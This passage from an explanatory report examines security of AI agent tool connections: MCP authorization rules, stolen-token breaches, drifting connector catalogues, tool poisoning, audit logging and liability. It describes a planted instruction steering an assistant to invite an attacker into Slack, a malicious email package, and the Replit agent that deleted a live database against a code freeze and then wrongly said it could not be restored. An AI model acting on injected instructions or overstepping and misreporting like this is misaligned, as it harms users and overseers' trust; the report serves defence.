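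The Model Context Protocol project's post on the release candidate says clients must check the issuer, but the changelog is less strict. It says authorization servers *should* include their name, and clients have to check it only if it is present. If an honest server leaves it out, the client has nothing to compare. The project expects a future version to make clients reject responses without the name. A draft of the specification adds that the check gives no protection if the client got the expected name from an unreliable source.

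The remaining July changes concern how clients identify themselves. Under the old method, a client could register automatically with any authorization server and receive credentials. Now it must not reuse those credentials with another authorization server, and it must register again if an MCP server switches to a new authorization server. The replacement method identifies a client by the web address where its description is published, so an authorization server can identify the domain responsible for it. Services can keep the old method for compatibility, and the project waits at least a year before removing a retired feature.

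These are sound rules against sending a token to the wrong party, but they would have done little in the four breaches. The attackers at Drift and Context.ai used genuine tokens with the services that had issued them, so the tokens would have passed both checks. MCP's rules also cover only the connection between the assistant and an MCP server, not how the platform behind that server stores its separate tokens for Gmail and Salesforce. At least until the July revision, the MCP specification even let a server's operator leave out authorization. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that whoever runs the server is still responsible for identifying agents, authorizing individual requests, and auditing.

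### Making a stolen token less useful

The attacker in the Composio breach had about eight hours to use GitHub accounts, judging by the period Composio told customers to check. If the stolen tokens had expired after an hour, the attacker would have lost access early that morning, unless they had also stolen the refresh tokens, as Klue's attacker did. Short lifetimes therefore help most when the platform keeps refresh tokens in a separate system, so that someone who breaks into the part that runs tools gets only tokens that will soon expire.

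Another remedy is to bind a token to its holder. The platform signs each request with a secret key, and the application rejects any token that arrives without the matching signature, so someone who had copied only the token couldn't use it. This would have been a strong defence against a thief who copied tokens from a cache and took them elsewhere, but a weaker one against someone running code inside the platform, who might be able to copy the key too or have the platform sign requests. Keeping the key in separate hardware would at least prevent copying, so the attacker would lose access once the platform removed them. But Gmail, Salesforce and Slack would each have to check the signatures, and a platform can't make them do so.

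Address allowlists are simpler. During the incident, Composio restricted each customer's API keys to the internet addresses that customer had used in the previous two weeks, so a thief using a stolen key from any other address would have received an error. The restriction also blocked some legitimate customers whose addresses had changed, and Composio let those without fixed addresses create unrestricted keys. More importantly, the restriction can't stop a thief from using a stolen GitHub token, because the thief sends it to GitHub, not Composio.

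To protect against stolen tokens, the application itself would have to accept them only from an allowlist of addresses. Larsen and colleagues list 20 internet addresses linked to the Drift attack, of which 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would have rejected those requests. The attacker might then have tried to send them from inside Drift's systems, but doing so unnoticed for ten days would have been harder. This seems like the most practical remedy for tool platforms because their calls come from a limited set of servers.

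Composio also now lets customers hold the encryption keys to their stored credentials. O'Leary describes a small program that runs in the customer's own cloud and is the only component that handles decrypted tokens. Composio holds only encrypted copies, so an attacker who stole its database couldn't use them. He adds that if the customer revokes the master key, every credential "goes dead immediately". This applies only to the encrypted copies. If a thief has already decrypted a token, the application still has to cancel it. An attacker with a valid Composio API key could presumably also still make calls through the platform.

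Composio sets up this arrangement separately for each customer, who then has to run the program and protect the master key. A bank might well prefer that, but a small developer who uses Composio to avoid managing credentials would have to do much of that work again.

None of these measures reduces what a stolen token permits. The Vercel employee's token was so useful because it carried every permission Context.ai had asked for. Google Workspace administrators can limit which outside apps employees may connect and what those apps may do, and a stricter setting would probably have stopped this attack without much disruption to Vercel's ordinary work.

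### One large store or many small ones

A central store attracts more effort from attackers than any one developer's database, but it may also be better defended, and a breach need not expose everything in it. Let p be the yearly chance that an attacker breaks into the central store, and f the share of its tokens that the attacker gets. Let q be the yearly chance that an average developer's own store loses all its tokens. If both arrangements hold the same number of tokens, the central store exposes fewer on average when

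$$p f < q.$$

The Composio breach is confirmed to have exposed 0.3% of the platform's tokens (f = 0.003). If Composio had a breach like that every year, it would still expose fewer tokens on average than separate stores would if more than 3 in 1,000 of them lost their tokens each year. If the exposed API keys gave access to a tenth of all connections, f would be about 0.1 and the threshold would rise to 1 in 10. If an attacker could take everything, as Google's advice to Drift's customers assumed, the platform would be safer only if attackers broke into it less often than into the average small store, even though it is a more valuable target.

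How well a platform divides up its tokens therefore matters as much as how well it keeps attackers out. Composio's confirmed figure is reassuring, but it isn't clear how much of it is due to the platform's design. The attacker may have wanted GitHub accounts or run out of time.

Nobody has published a good estimate of q. When a platform with a million connections has a breach, it has to tell thousands of customers, and journalists and security firms write about it. A developer who leaves forty users' tokens in a log file may never notice the mistake, and if an attacker uses the tokens, the victims may not trace the attack to that developer. Counting published breaches therefore makes small stores look safer than they are.

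The averages also don't show whether losses are spread out or happen all at once. A thousand separate breaches over several years would give each company time to respond, and attackers would have to break in each time. With a central store, thousands of companies may have to replace their credentials at the same time. Composio deleted the API keys of customers whose tokens probably hadn't leaked, because it couldn't rule out that they had. For this kind of disruption, f is close to 1 even when the theft is small.

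A central store makes it easier to respond once somebody detects an attack. Composio could revoke tokens for about 100 connectors from one place within days. If a thousand developers had held their own tokens, each would have had to work out how to revoke them. Detection is less dependable, since Klue needed a warning from Salesforce, and Context.ai learned from Vercel that tokens were missing. Composio seems to have noticed its attacker within hours, but Hyperagent still had to find the activity in its own account.

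Two of Composio's customers responded by relying on it less. Hyperagent began building its own integrations for widely used applications such as Google's and GitHub's, and it now keeps the credentials for some services itself. One fewer company handles those credentials, but Hyperagent must now protect a store much like those that attackers emptied at Drift and Klue.

Mintlify, which makes software for publishing documentation, had divided its credentials before the breach. It used Composio for its Slack agent and automated workflows but handled GitHub and GitLab connections itself, so according to Mintlify (2026) those connections were never exposed to Composio. The company ended its Composio integrations and is looking for a secure way to restore the affected features. The sales assistant's developer could likewise store the Gmail tokens herself, since they are probably the most damaging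 to lose, and leave the Slack tokens with the platform. This is worth the extra work only if she can protect the Gmail tokens at least as well as the platform would.

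## Whether a changing catalogue of tools can be vetted

Wherever the developer keeps the tokens, she also has to decide which tools may use them. Each approach to safety relies on somebody knowing what those tools do. An administrator who blocks destructive tools relies on their labels, a classifier relies partly on their names, and CaMeL relies on their descriptions. This knowledge usually comes from a single review, and the toolmaker may change the tool afterward, which is called drift.

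### What the directories and the registry check

To get into OpenAI's directory, a developer must verify her identity or her company's and prove that she controls the server's domain. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, automated checks scan her tools. She also gives the reviewers a test account, a video, five requests the tools should handle and three they should not carry out. This process should catch most tools that don't work or don't match their descriptions. It is weaker against a malicious developer, who knows which account the reviewers use and could make her server misbehave only for other accounts.

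Anthropic scans each submitted server automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. It selects some of the most useful ones for a "Verified" label, which requires reviewers to test every tool, but it says verification "isn't a security audit". Anthropic's criteria require separate tools for reading and writing, and forbid hidden instructions and descriptions that interfere with Claude's use of other tools. Developers must also mark each tool as read-only or destructive where that applies. Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user but always asks before running a destructive one, so the developer's label helps determine whether Claude asks.

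The official MCP Registry is an open list of servers that other catalogues and clients can draw on. Its *Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry removes malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but it keeps servers with security vulnerabilities and leaves code scanning to others. It is stricter than Anthropic in one respect, because publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or domain in a server's name, while Anthropic asks for no technical proof of domain ownership.

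| Catalogue | Before listing | When a listed server's tools change | When its address changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's directory | Automated checks and human review | A daily scan passes or holds each change | The developer has to contact OpenAI |
| Anthropic's directory | Automated scan; Verified connectors also get functional tests | The developer deploys the change without resubmitting | Existing connections keep the old address |
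| MCP Registry | The publisher proves control of the name | The registry doesn't record tools | Installed clients get no notice |

OpenAI used to require a new review for every change to a tool. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, ChatGPT kept a reviewed snapshot of each tool's description until OpenAI approved a new version. In another thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a developer reports waiting about two weeks for approval. Now OpenAI scans each server daily and publishes eligible changes once they pass automated checks. If the scan flags a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old description. New tools stay unavailable until approved, but the documentation doesn't make clear when a person must approve them.

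Anthropic leaves more to the developer. A reviewer must approve changes to a listing's text, and Anthropic re-reviews a published connector if its name changes. But a developer can add a tool that deletes files just by updating her server. In its directory policy of April 2026, Anthropic promises "initial and ongoing reviews" (Anthropic (2026)), while an earlier version of its *Manage your listing after publishing* said there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up new tools on its next connection. Both can be true if Anthropic reviews listed servers when something draws its attention.

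### Six weeks of changes

PromptArmor tracked the connectors in both directories from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of 2,517, or 37 percent, had changed (*Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*). Developers added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already live and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained tools that can write, and 12 existing tools changed from read-only to write.

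Dropbox went from 8 tools to 24. Ten of them could write, up from three, and four could delete or overwrite something, up from none. Slack went from 14 tools to 32, and the new ones could create channels, invite people, and edit or delete messages.

Suppose the sales assistant's developer approved the Slack connector in May and allowed the assistant to post only in #sales, which had no outside members. If the assistant gets new tools automatically, and the invitation tool works for people outside the company, a planted instruction could make the assistant invite the attacker to #sales. The assistant would still post only where it was allowed, but the attacker could read the posts.

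A new tool that needs a scope the user hasn't approved won't work until she signs in again. A new tool that needs only scopes she has already approved can work immediately, unless an administrator has set ChatGPT to leave newly added actions off. Another disadvantage of approving broad scopes is therefore that more new tools can work without a new sign-in.

The newest kind of change affects more than one tool. ChatGPT added a field that lets connectors add general instructions to the model's context, and by the end of June, 283 connectors were using it. Aleph, for example, uses it to tell the agent to submit feedback whenever a tool returns a wrong or misleading result. Aleph probably wants to improve its product, but PromptArmor points out that the feedback could contain sensitive data the user was working with. A company that approved Aleph's connector before the field existed did not approve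 this instruction.

The directories also grew quickly between early May and the end of June. ChatGPT's went from 1,014 connectors to 1,933 and Claude's from 428 to 535. The number of tools rose from 7,148 to 20,214 in ChatGPT and from 5,905 to 7,750 in Claude. People could probably still review new tools at a growth rate like ChatGPT's. At ten minutes each, 13,000 new tools would take about 2,200 hours, or seven full-time reviewers over eight weeks, which OpenAI could easily afford. It is less clear how much a reviewer could learn about a tool's hidden behaviour in ten minutes.

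PromptArmor sells monitoring of these changes, and its headline makes them sound more alarming than they are. The headline figure of one change every nine minutes would mean about 6,700 in six weeks, but the categories PromptArmor lists total 3,937, so the figure must include other events. Many of the changes are ordinary product updates. For example, Miro, an online whiteboard, went from 5 tools to 31, and its customers presumably wanted an agent that could create boards. PromptArmor doesn't identify any of the changes as an attack.

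At the average rate, a company with 20 connectors can expect about seven to change in six weeks. The true figure could be higher or lower because the 2,517 connectors probably include many that were added during the study. Those had less time to change but may have been less stable.

### Drift in the open registry

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the whole MCP Registry as it stood in August 2026. Of its 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Of the servers with multiple versions, 51.1 percent had changed their description, software packages or address between versions. At least one change was silent for 40.6 percent, meaning that the server's description or destination changed while its identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers (4.2 percent) moved to a different host.

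Most of the silent changes are rewritten descriptions, and a registry description has at most 100 characters, so many may be minor edits to a slogan. Kraishan also expects that most of the 370 moves were routine, but he is concerned that a client can't distinguish a company that changed its hosting provider from an attacker who took over its entry. The 51.1 percent falls to 21 percent when all servers in the registry are counted, because a server with only one version can't have changed by this measure.

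Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical user's review describes a server that had already changed the same day. But he measured from a server's first version, when developers often correct mistakes, rather than from the day a user installed it. Someone who reviews a server two months later may find it much more stable.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, supports this. Bharti, an independent researcher, used 120 snapshots of the same registry taken over 89 days, from late April to late July 2026. In a typical day, about 1.5 percent of entries changed. If a different set of servers changed each day, the share changed after 30 days would be

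$$1-(1-0.01465)^{30} \approx 35.8\%.$$

The measured share was 11.9 percent, because the same servers kept changing. Three-quarters of the servers never changed, while the most active 5 percent accounted for 61 percent of the changes. Changes were much more common in a server's first week than in its tenth.

A catalogue could save effort by rechecking only the servers that change most often, but this missed most later description changes in Bharti's test. He ranked servers by their past changes and rechecked the top 5 percent. This caught about 20 percent of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed, and about 10 percent when servers added after the ranking were included. Few servers had an earlier description change to rank them by, and roughly half of the later changes were on servers that didn't exist when he made the ranking.

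Neither study could detect changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't record them. A server could add a tool for deleting customer records without any change to its registry entry. PromptArmor tracked tools, which may partly explain its higher figures. The connectors it studied also belong largely to companies that are actively developing their products, whereas the median server in the registry has one star on GitHub and perhaps very few users.

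### How many servers have serious faults

Kraishan also obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers and scanned it for patterns that suggest security faults. The scanner flagged at least one high-severity fault in 11.14 percent of them. Pattern-matching produces many false alarms, so he checked a sample of 42 findings from each class of fault by hand. He then multiplied the scanner's rate for each class by the share of sampled findings that were real faults.

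| High-severity fault | Servers flagged | Real findings in the sample | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper protection | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Passes a caller's token to another service | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |
| Lets input run as a command | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |

Few servers have more than one fault, so the corrected rates can be added together, which gives Kraishan's estimate of about 7.6 percent. The true rate could be higher, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add faults the scanner missed. Kraishan also judged every sample himself. His result still shows that an uncorrected scan can be very misleading, since five out of six apparent command-injection faults weren't real.

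The scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers, whereas Hasan and colleagues' smaller study reported a rate of 5.5 percent and Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports it on 47 of 414 servers. The researchers counted different things. Kraishan looked for a few obvious kinds of hidden instruction in source code and excluded harmless uses of similar words. Padilla's category also includes servers whose tool list changed without notice during a test, and he hasn't measured how often his tests raise false alarms. Together, these figures suggest that crude poisoning is rare in the registry, but they can't show how common well-disguised attacks are.

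In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 of the 640 live servers he had confirmed on the public internet and reported 68 vulnerabilities to their maintainers. Of the tested servers, 91.8 percent lacked OAuth, but he tested only servers he could reach without signing in, which would have excluded many well-protected ones. Some servers without OAuth are also protected by keys or fixed passwords. In one of his four scans, 106 of 464 servers, or 23 percent, let anyone call their tools without a credential.

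Padilla also found that 193 of those 464 servers were unreachable three days later, so an audit of the public internet goes out of date very quickly. He attributes the disappearances mostly to experiments, test deployments and developers' own machines going offline. A company is unlikely to choose such a server for its sales team, so the figure is weak evidence about the connectors for Gmail, Salesforce and Slack.

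### A package that turned malicious

In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported on postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send messages through the email service Postmark. Someone unconnected with Postmark had published it on npm, a site programmers use to install JavaScript code. The first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. By then, people were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. The developer later deleted it from npm, but this didn't remove it from the computers where people had installed it.

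If the sales assistant had used postmark-mcp, the tool would have stolen its emails to Acme while delivering them as usual and reporting success. Neither a classifier nor CaMeL would have prevented this, because nobody had deceived the model and the agent was using the tool correctly. The classifier would have examined an email that the salesperson had asked for, and CaMeL would have allowed the call because the recipient was correct.

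Reviewing the first fifteen versions wouldn't have helped either, unless users had stayed on one of them. Many installations fetch the newest version automatically, which normally protects users because updates fix faults, but in this case it delivered the malicious line.

### Pinning, signing and fresh consent

Pinning means recording exactly what somebody approved and refusing anything else until she approves the change. For a tool's description, it works like this:

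1. When the administrator approves the tool, the client computes a hash of its name, description and input schema. A hash is a short string that, for practical purposes, changes whenever the text changes.
2. Each time the client fetches the tool list, it computes the hash again.
3. If the two differ, the client withholds the tool and shows someone the old and new text.

This comparison would detect any of the 1,127 rewritten descriptions in PromptArmor's study. It has to process the text the same way each time. Bharti's first check flagged 781 records as outdated, but 34 were false alarms because it counted spaces that the original program had removed. Kraishan recommends that clients also pin a server's address and treat a new host as a change that needs fresh consent. Anthropic already does something similar, since an existing connection stays on its old address until the user removes the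 connector and adds it again.

For software that runs on the user's own computer, the client can pin a hash of the whole package. This would have kept users of postmark-mcp on a harmless version. But they would also have missed any security fixes until someone reviewed a newer version, so pinning requires someone to keep reviewing updates.

Developers can sign each release with a secret key, and the client then checks the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the release since. This protects users if an attacker breaks into the site that distributes the package. It wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, whose own developer published the malicious version and could have signed it. Kraishan reports that signing is still largely absent from the MCP ecosystem. The registry prevents publishers from altering the record of a version after release, according to the Model Context Protocol project,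 but that record doesn't include the tools.

Asking for consent after every change would lead to the same fatigue as asking about every call. At PromptArmor's rate, about 18 of a company's 50 connectors would change in six weeks, some several times. It would be more sensible to ask only when a connector gains a tool that writes or deletes, moves to another host or requests wider scopes. An automated check could compare rewritten descriptions with the earlier versions and flag suspicious ones. Connectors go from read-only to writing rarely enough to keep these requests manageable. At the study's rate, the same company would see one such change every three or four months.

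Continuous scanning is practical, at least for descriptions. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes, which would mean about 39 checks a day in the registry, and also rescanning the whole catalogue regularly. Rescanning 19,000 servers takes about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly, or about 630 if done monthly. Bharti saw the need for this in his own scanner's results. About 4 percent of its published verdicts referred to descriptions that were no longer in the registry, and half of those verdicts were already out of date when the scanner made them.

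### When the behaviour changes and the description doesn't

A remote server runs on its developer's computers, so its users have no package to pin. Suppose an outside company runs the server that the sales assistant uses to post to Slack. The company or an intruder could add a line of code that copies every message to another address. The tool's name, description and schema would not change, so their hash would stay the same. The assistant would send the same call and get the same reply, and the message would still appear in #sales.

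OpenAI's earlier system of reviewed snapshots also could not prevent changes to the server behind an approved tool. According to a reply in the forum thread on versioning, OpenAI fixed the tool list when the developer submitted it, but calls still went to the developer's live server. The present system of daily scans can hold back a new description, but the server behind an approved one can still change. A signature on the description would remain valid after such a change.

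Test calls can detect some of this. A scanner could send an invented email address through the tool and watch for messages to it, but this would miss a thief who only read the stolen text. A server could also recognise the scanner's account and behave well during the test. Padilla's test for changing tools fetches the tool list, then fetches it again about 30 seconds later or after using a tool, so a server that waited a week before changing its tools would pass.

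Choosing who runs the server is probably the most useful protection. If Slack runs its own connector, secretly copying a team's messages would give it nothing it doesn't already have. Anthropic's criteria encourage this by requiring a server to call its developer's own service or one it legitimately relays. An independent company that relays messages to Slack adds another party that can read them. A platform such as Composio also adds a party, but it runs tools on its own infrastructure, so it can at least pin and test the code before its customers' agents use it.

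The developer of the sales assistant needs only three applications, all from large companies. She can use those companies' own connectors where they exist, switch on only the tools she needs, and have the client withhold any tools added later. A user whose agent searches thousands of connectors for a suitable tool has no comparable list to check and has to rely on the catalogue operator's last review.

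## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose the developer gives the sales assistant permission to send mail after all. The salesperson asks it only to follow up with Acme, but it emails Acme an offer of 30 percent off a $200,000 contract. Acme accepts, and the salesperson's employer now stands to lose $60,000. At least seven parties had a part in that email, and each can see and control different things.

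| Party | What it controls | What it can know |
|---|---|---|
| The salesperson (user) | The request, the accounts she connects, any approvals | What she asked for and approved, but perhaps not what the model read |
| Her employer (deploying company) | Who may use the assistant, and with which tools | Its own policies and the logs of its Gmail and Salesforce accounts |
| The software company (agent builder) | The model, the prompt, the tools on offer, the approval screen | The whole conversation, if it keeps a transcript |
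| The model developer | Training and built-in safeguards | How the model behaves in tests, and the text of this request for as long as it stores it |
| The tool platform | Tokens, policy checks, carrying out the call | The call and its result, but not what led to it |
| The tool's author | The tool's description and code | What changed between versions, and the calls themselves if it runs the server |
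| The application (Gmail) | What a token permits | Which account sent what, and when |

One company can fill several of these roles. When someone connects an account to ChatGPT, OpenAI develops the model, builds the agent and runs most of the platform.

Who is at fault depends largely on where the 30 percent came from. The salesperson may have written "offer whatever it takes". Acme may have claimed in an earlier email that her manager had agreed to the discount. A tool's description may have included an instruction to apply a standard reduction, or the model may have invented the figure. Acme would have received the same email in each case, and probably only the software company has the text that would show which of these happened.

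Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge by that person afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements. They arrange the parties in five layers: the user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tool. The operator selects the models and tools, sets the policies and "assumes operational responsibility". For the sales assistant, the software company chose the model and tools and the employer set the policies, so each can say that the other was the operator.

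### Whose name is in the log

The platform sends the email with the salesperson's own Gmail token, so Google's log shows her as the sender. The log may also name the app she authorized, which could be the platform's, but it can't show whether she or a model wrote the email. An investigator with only this log would conclude that she offered the discount. One advantage of this arrangement is that the assistant can't open anything in Gmail or Salesforce that she couldn't open herself.

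The employer could instead give the assistant its own account. The log would then show that the assistant had acted, and an administrator could suspend it without locking anybody out of their mail. But the log would no longer show which salesperson the assistant was working for. The account would also need access to every deal that any salesperson might ask about. This would recreate the confused deputy problem with an employee instead of an outside attacker, because a new recruit could have the assistant read her director's deals.

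A third method puts both names in the token. OAuth Token Exchange, an extension of OAuth from 2020, distinguishes impersonation, where the agent simply appears as the user, from delegation, where it appears as itself acting for her. The body of a delegated token could look like this (the field names are the standard's, the values illustrative):

```json
{
  "sub": "salesperson@example.com",
  "act": {"sub": "sales-assistant"},
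  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "scope": "mail.send"
}
```

The `sub` field names the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` names the agent. The application can apply the salesperson's permissions, add stricter limits for the assistant, and log both names. If the assistant hands the job to a second agent, the new token can name the second agent in `act` and nest the assistant inside it. But the standard lets applications base access decisions only on the user and the current agent. Earlier agents are listed only for information, so an application that distrusts one of them has no standard way to refuse the call for that reason.

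A delegated token is the best of the three for finding out what happened, but Gmail and Salesforce have to accept such tokens and log both names. Until they do, the platform's own log is the place to look for the agent's name. Like a scope, a delegated token also can't show whether the salesperson wanted to offer 30 percent.

MCP doesn't fill this gap. According to the NSA's May 2026 guidance, the protocol doesn't define how to tie a session to an identity and leaves that to implementers. Many implementations had no authentication, and those with it often didn't distinguish between reading a record and deleting it. Even under the July revision, a token that names only the user can be valid.

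### What the record has to contain

To find out where the discount came from, an investigator would need an entry roughly like this one for each call (all values illustrative):

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T09:14:07Z",
  "trace_id": "4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736",
  "user": "salesperson@example.com",
  "request": "Follow up with Acme about the contract",
  "agent": "sales-assistant, version 3.2",
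  "model": "exact model and version",
  "tool": "GMAIL_SEND_EMAIL",
  "tool_hash": "9c1e...",
  "arguments": {"to": "buyer@acme.example", "body": "...30 percent..."},
  "permission": {"scope": "mail.send", "policy": "sales, version 12"},
  "approved_by": "standing rule, no person",
  "sources_read": ["user request", "Gmail message 18f2 from Acme"],
  "result_hash": "e07b..."
}
```

The NSA recommends logging the exact arguments of every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The `tool_hash` field is meant to reveal drift in the tool. Recording the model's version matters for a similar reason, because a company that has since switched models would otherwise test the wrong one.

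The field that logs are most likely to lack is `sources_read`. Surapani and colleagues use two graphs to explain why it's needed. The first records who passed authority to whom, here from the salesperson to her employer, to the assistant, to Gmail. The second records where content came from, which may be from Acme's earlier email through the model to the offer. Gmail appears in both because it carries out the assistant's calls and also supplies text that strangers wrote. A log of the first graph alone would show an authorized agent making a permitted call. Adding the second would reveal that the 30 percent figure first appeared in a message from the customer who benefited from it.

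The approval field should also show whether a person clicked to approve this particular email or a rule allowed all emails. Even a click is only modest evidence of consent if the person approves nearly everything, as users of programming agents tend to do.

No single party can write the whole entry. The software company has the request, the model and the sources, the platform has the permission and the arguments, and Gmail can confirm delivery. They need a shared identifier to combine their records, and MCP has a place for one. It reserves three optional fields for tracing, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, in the part of a message set aside for metadata. The format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains many of the web's standards. A `traceparent` looks like this:

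```text
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long string identifies the whole task and stays the same as the task moves from the assistant to the platform to a tool's server. The shorter string identifies one step, and each party replaces it with its own. The last two digits show whether the sender may have recorded the step. If everyone keeps the long string, an investigator can search all three companies' logs for it and put the steps in order.

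Engineers designed these fields to help find slow or broken components. The fields don't record who the user was, which model chose the call, what permission applied or who approved it, so they fall well short of an audit record. A developer could put the user's name in `baggage`, which accepts arbitrary labels, but the format doesn't protect those labels from being altered in transit. Tracing systems also commonly keep only a sample of requests to save money. If a company keeps one trace in a hundred, there is a 99 percent chance that it didn't keep the one for the Acme email. Sampling is fine for measuring speed, but an audit log has to keep every call that changes or sends something.

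The NSA suggests adding cryptographic signatures to MCP messages, along with an expiry time and protection against someone resending an old message. The platform could then prove which system sent the call, and neither side could change its copy without being detected. This would solve only part of the problem, because a signed call can still be one that nobody wanted.

Complete logs create a security risk because they copy customers' emails and prices into another place that attackers can reach. Storing only a hash of each result is safer, but a hash can only confirm that a copy kept elsewhere is genuine. For a sales assistant, it seems reasonable to keep the full text of outgoing messages, since they are few and may bind the company. For messages the assistant reads, hashes and message identifiers seem enough, since Gmail still has the originals unless somebody deletes them.

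Most deployments are probably far from this. The NSA writes that MCP gives only basic guidance on logging, and that many implementations log nothing or only minimal operational data. Rerunning the task is a poor substitute for a log, because a model may interpret the same request differently depending on what else is in its context.

### The dispute over MCP's local servers

Even a perfect log would not settle who was responsible for preventing the harm. Anthropic and the security firm OX Security disagreed about this in April 2026.

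An MCP server can run on a remote computer or on the same machine as the client. In the local arrangement, called STDIO, the client starts the server as an ordinary program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. Anthropic's software kits for building MCP clients take the command for starting the server, such as the program's name and a few settings, from the configuration and pass it to the operating system.

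OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical vulnerability. OX's researchers found it while testing GPT Researcher, a tool that let users configure their own MCP servers. They entered an operating-system command where the program's name should go. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that no MCP server started and the tool returned an error, but the command had already run. On a publicly accessible web service, this gives a stranger control of the machine. OX says it ran commands on six live services of companies with paying customers, made more than 30 disclosures, and obtained 10 entries rated high or critical in the public list of vulnerabilities.

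Anthropic told OX that this was expected behaviour. The company didn't consider it a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and to make clear that developers are responsible for securing their own code. LangChain, whose adapter GPT Researcher used, also called the behaviour expected.

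OX replies that "developers are not security engineers". Tens of thousands of them build on kits they trust, and each would have to discover the danger independently, whereas Anthropic could address it once for everyone. ARMO, another security vendor, accepts that the research is real but objects to singling out MCP. It argues that programming tools such as Visual Studio Code, package installers and Git have for years read project files that can run commands, and nobody treats each case as a flaw in the whole supply chain.

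ARMO's comparison and Anthropic's defence are persuasive for a programmer who adds a server on her own laptop. She chose the program, and a client that couldn't start it would be useless. Both arguments are much weaker for a web service like GPT Researcher, where a visitor enters a command that runs on somebody else's machine without the owner being asked to approve it. The kit receives the same text either way, so it can't distinguish the two cases. A list of permitted programs would help less than it seems to, since a program such as `python` will run whatever code its settings point to. The web service's developer has to keep visitors from choosing the command, and Anthropic could have made this much harder to overlook by having the kit refuse commands until the developer explicitly allowed them.

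OX's figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers are a poor guide to how many machines an attacker could take over. Many downloads are repeat installations, and a local server is exposed only if an outsider can influence its configuration. The sales assistant reaches its tools through a platform's web interface, so it wouldn't be affected unless the platform let customers enter such commands.

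The NSA's guidance, published the following month, is closer to OX on the cause and to Anthropic on the remedy. It says MCP was released with a flexible, underspecified design, and that the problems require changes from the protocol upward. But most of its recommendations are for companies that use MCP now. It advises them to choose maintained servers, run each tool in a sandbox, check every argument against its schema, keep an inventory of servers and versions, and scan their networks for unapproved servers. For agents in general, it refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and allied agencies published at the end of April 2026. Neither document is law, but a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful company would have done, so ignoring them would be a legal risk as well as a technical one.

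### A deleted database

An agent can do serious damage without an attacker's involvement, using only the access it was given. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for founders of software companies, was building an application with the programming agent of Replit, which also hosts its users' applications. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran commands that emptied the live database. According to the agent, the database had held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

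Lemkin published the exchange as it happened. The agent admitted that it had ignored his instruction. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it. The agent's account was only partly right, which is a good reason to keep a log that doesn't depend on what an agent says about itself.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He also said that Replit would keep its users' development and live databases separate and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Lemkin lost time, Replit paid for the refund and the repairs, and no court had to divide the losses between them. The case was unusually simple because Replit built the agent, ran the tools and hosted the database, so it couldn't blame another company, and because the backup kept the damage small.

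Lemkin's repeated instructions did not prevent the deletion, but separate databases would have, however badly the agent behaved. The sales assistant works on the real Acme deal, so it has no equivalent of a test database.

More ordinary faults can also do harm. If Gmail sends the assistant's message but the confirmation gets lost, the assistant may try again, and Acme receives two offers. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency and leaves it to other layers, where developers may overlook it. To prevent duplicates, developers have to build a safeguard, such as having the sender attach a unique number to each message so that the receiving side can discard repeats.

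### What the law has settled

In the places that have addressed the question, the law is reasonably clear that a company can't escape liability by saying its AI acted on its own.

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page on the same website that contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline negligent, and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

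People often cite the case for more than it can support. The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot gave wrong information but took no action in anyone's account. But the reasoning easily applies to the offer to Acme, which also came from a system the company had chosen to put in front of a customer.

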